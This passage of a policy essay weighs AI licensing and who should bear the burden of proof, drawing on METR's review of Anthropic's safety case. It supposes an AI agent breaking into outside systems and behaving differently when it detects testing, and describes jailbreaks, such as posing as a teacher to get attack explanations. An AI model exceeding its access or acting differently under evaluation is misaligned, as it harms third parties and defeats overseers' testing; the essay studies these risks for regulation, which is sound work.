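METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of their safeguards or alignment training. Buhl and colleagues sketch this kind of argument, which becomes weaker as models improve. Accepting it for one model would give a regulator no reason to accept it for the next. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

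The review is also a good argument for giving reviewers confidential access. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A law that requires only publication, like California's, might not have revealed this.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The earlier review is useful because a model can do serious damage inside the company. But OpenAI imposed these requirements on itself and can change them. Its adoption of safety cases is evidence that a leading developer considers them practical, but it is much weaker evidence that they can prove a model safe.

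### The objections

Opponents of licensing can use METR's findings to argue that the burden amounts to a ban, because no developer can get a licence if the best available evidence cannot rule out misalignment. Regulators can avoid this by choosing a standard that companies have some chance of meeting. They can also limit the release, because the threshold rises when a mistake would do less harm. In the earlier example, cutting that harm to a third raised the threshold from 10 to 25 percent. A model with a 15 percent chance of being unsafe should then not get a full release, but it could go to a few thousand monitored users if that limit also cut the harm to a third.

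This reply fails if even a limited release could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The risk threshold might then be one in 10,000 or lower, and no current safety case could show that a model meets it. Requiring proof would therefore ban such a model until the science improved. Supporters of licensing should accept and defend this consequence, because a ban may be the right policy in that case.

Licensing can also favour incumbents. A $50 million approval would add 0.5 percent to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 50 percent to those of one that spends $100 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, so large developers do not always see it as a threat. But some in the industry have objected even to the audits in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan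 AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act addresses the burden on smaller developers by applying the strictest duties only to the biggest spenders.

That protects small companies, but spending is a poor measure of danger. A cheap model trained to design viruses could be more dangerous than an expensive one that writes marketing copy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels instead, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with stronger safeguards at each level. A small company with a dangerous model would then face the same requirements as a large one. This would still favour incumbents, but only where the danger justified the stronger safeguards.

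Delays have been modest so far. The government held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 for about twelve days, while its partners could still use the model. A year-long review would be much worse, because newer models would probably have overtaken the approved one. Requiring approval for every change could also delay safety repairs. A licence should therefore let a developer tighten safeguards without asking first, but require a new review when the developer adds capabilities or removes protections.

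The danger that a government will abuse its licensing power is harder to answer. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that gives early access to one political party but not the other, or blocks a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. If the standard were unpublished, outsiders could not tell such a decision from a genuine safety judgment. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to override a restriction.

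These protections would help, but court review can be too slow. A model taken offline for six months may have lost most of its commercial value by the time its developer wins. An emergency order should therefore expire after a few weeks unless an independent decision-maker renews it. If the renewal hearing came before the order expired, the developer could still have to prove that its repair worked, so the time limit would not automatically return a dangerous model to the public.

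### Dividing the burden

The case for making the developer prove safety is strongest before release, when the developer has nearly all the evidence. After release, if the developer had to disprove every complaint, anyone could stop a model by finding a trivial jailbreak. A divided burden of proof gives each side different tasks.

Before release, the developer must make a safety case, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The required confidence rises with the harm the model could do. After release, a challenger must show a reproducible failure that reaches a severity level the regulator has published in advance. The model is then presumed unsafe in its current form until the developer proves that it has contained or repaired the failure.

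The default response to a failure depends on whether people could undo the harm. If the model gives wrong tax advice, it stays online while the developer works on the problem, because customers can correct their returns. If the failure gives attackers something they can keep, such as a working cyberweapon, the developer must restrict the affected capability at once. An independent body should confirm the failure and its severity within days, so that a false report does not keep the restriction in place for long.

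Suppose a researcher finds that a user can get a model to explain a common database attack by posing as a teacher. The trick works in 19 of 20 attempts. The failure is reproducible, but it would get the lowest rating on Anthropic's severity scale because ordinary tutorials teach the same attack. The researcher has therefore not met the challenger's burden, and the model stays online. The developer may still repair the fault but does not have to prove anything to the regulator. Amazon's finding would have led to the same result if Anthropic's tests of other models were right.

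Now suppose another researcher finds a prompt that makes the model write code to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the control software of many power stations. It works in eight of eight attempts, and an independent laboratory repeats the result. Five other public models fail in all 100 attempts each, which puts each one's success rate below about 3 percent. The challenger has shown a severe failure, and an attacker who already has the code will still have it after the developer fixes the model. The developer must immediately block this kind of work or limit it to vetted security teams. Translation and homework help could continue, unless the developer cannot separate the dangerous capability from the rest.

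To have the restriction lifted, the developer must show that its new safeguard works. Suppose the rule allows an attacker with 300 independent attempts no more than a 5 percent chance of success. As calculated earlier, the safeguard may then fail at most once in 5,850 attempts on average. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 17,500 attempts without a failure, which automated testing could provide.

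The testers should also vary the prompt, since an attacker would. But the developer should not have to prove that no other severe failure exists. No test could prove that, so the requirement would make every temporary restriction permanent.

### Where it breaks

A severe failure may be too rare to reproduce. Suppose an AI agent breaks into an outside system once in 10,000 tasks. A challenger who runs 1,000 tasks has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing this, and the chance is lower if the model detects that it is being tested. The regulator should therefore accept a reliable log of a single severe incident without requiring the challenger to reproduce it. This gives less protection against flukes, but the company can use its own logs to show that the incident had another cause.

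Outside challengers also can't test models that a company uses only internally. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, but someone would have to discover a problem first. For these models, either the developer keeps the burden of proof throughout or evaluators inside the company act as the challengers.

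Several minor failures can combine into a serious one. One jailbreak might reveal how to find a flaw, another how to exploit it and a third how to avoid detection. Each could score too low to trigger a regulatory response, even if an attacker could do serious harm by combining them. The challenger should therefore be allowed to submit the whole sequence as one failure. A rival company could also deliberately send in so many reports that the regulator has no time for the important ones. Requiring a working demonstration with each report would discourage this, although AI models can now produce demonstrations easily too.

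Restricting a model by default does not work once the developer has published its weights, because anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer would have to prove before publication that the model was safe without those safeguards.

The same is true of any model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe. No challenger can reproduce the failure in time, and there may be nothing left to repair, so the divided burden depends entirely on the safety case made before release. METR's review suggests that developers cannot yet make that case with high confidence once a model's own limitations no longer keep it safe. Until they can, a regulator should refuse to license such a model.
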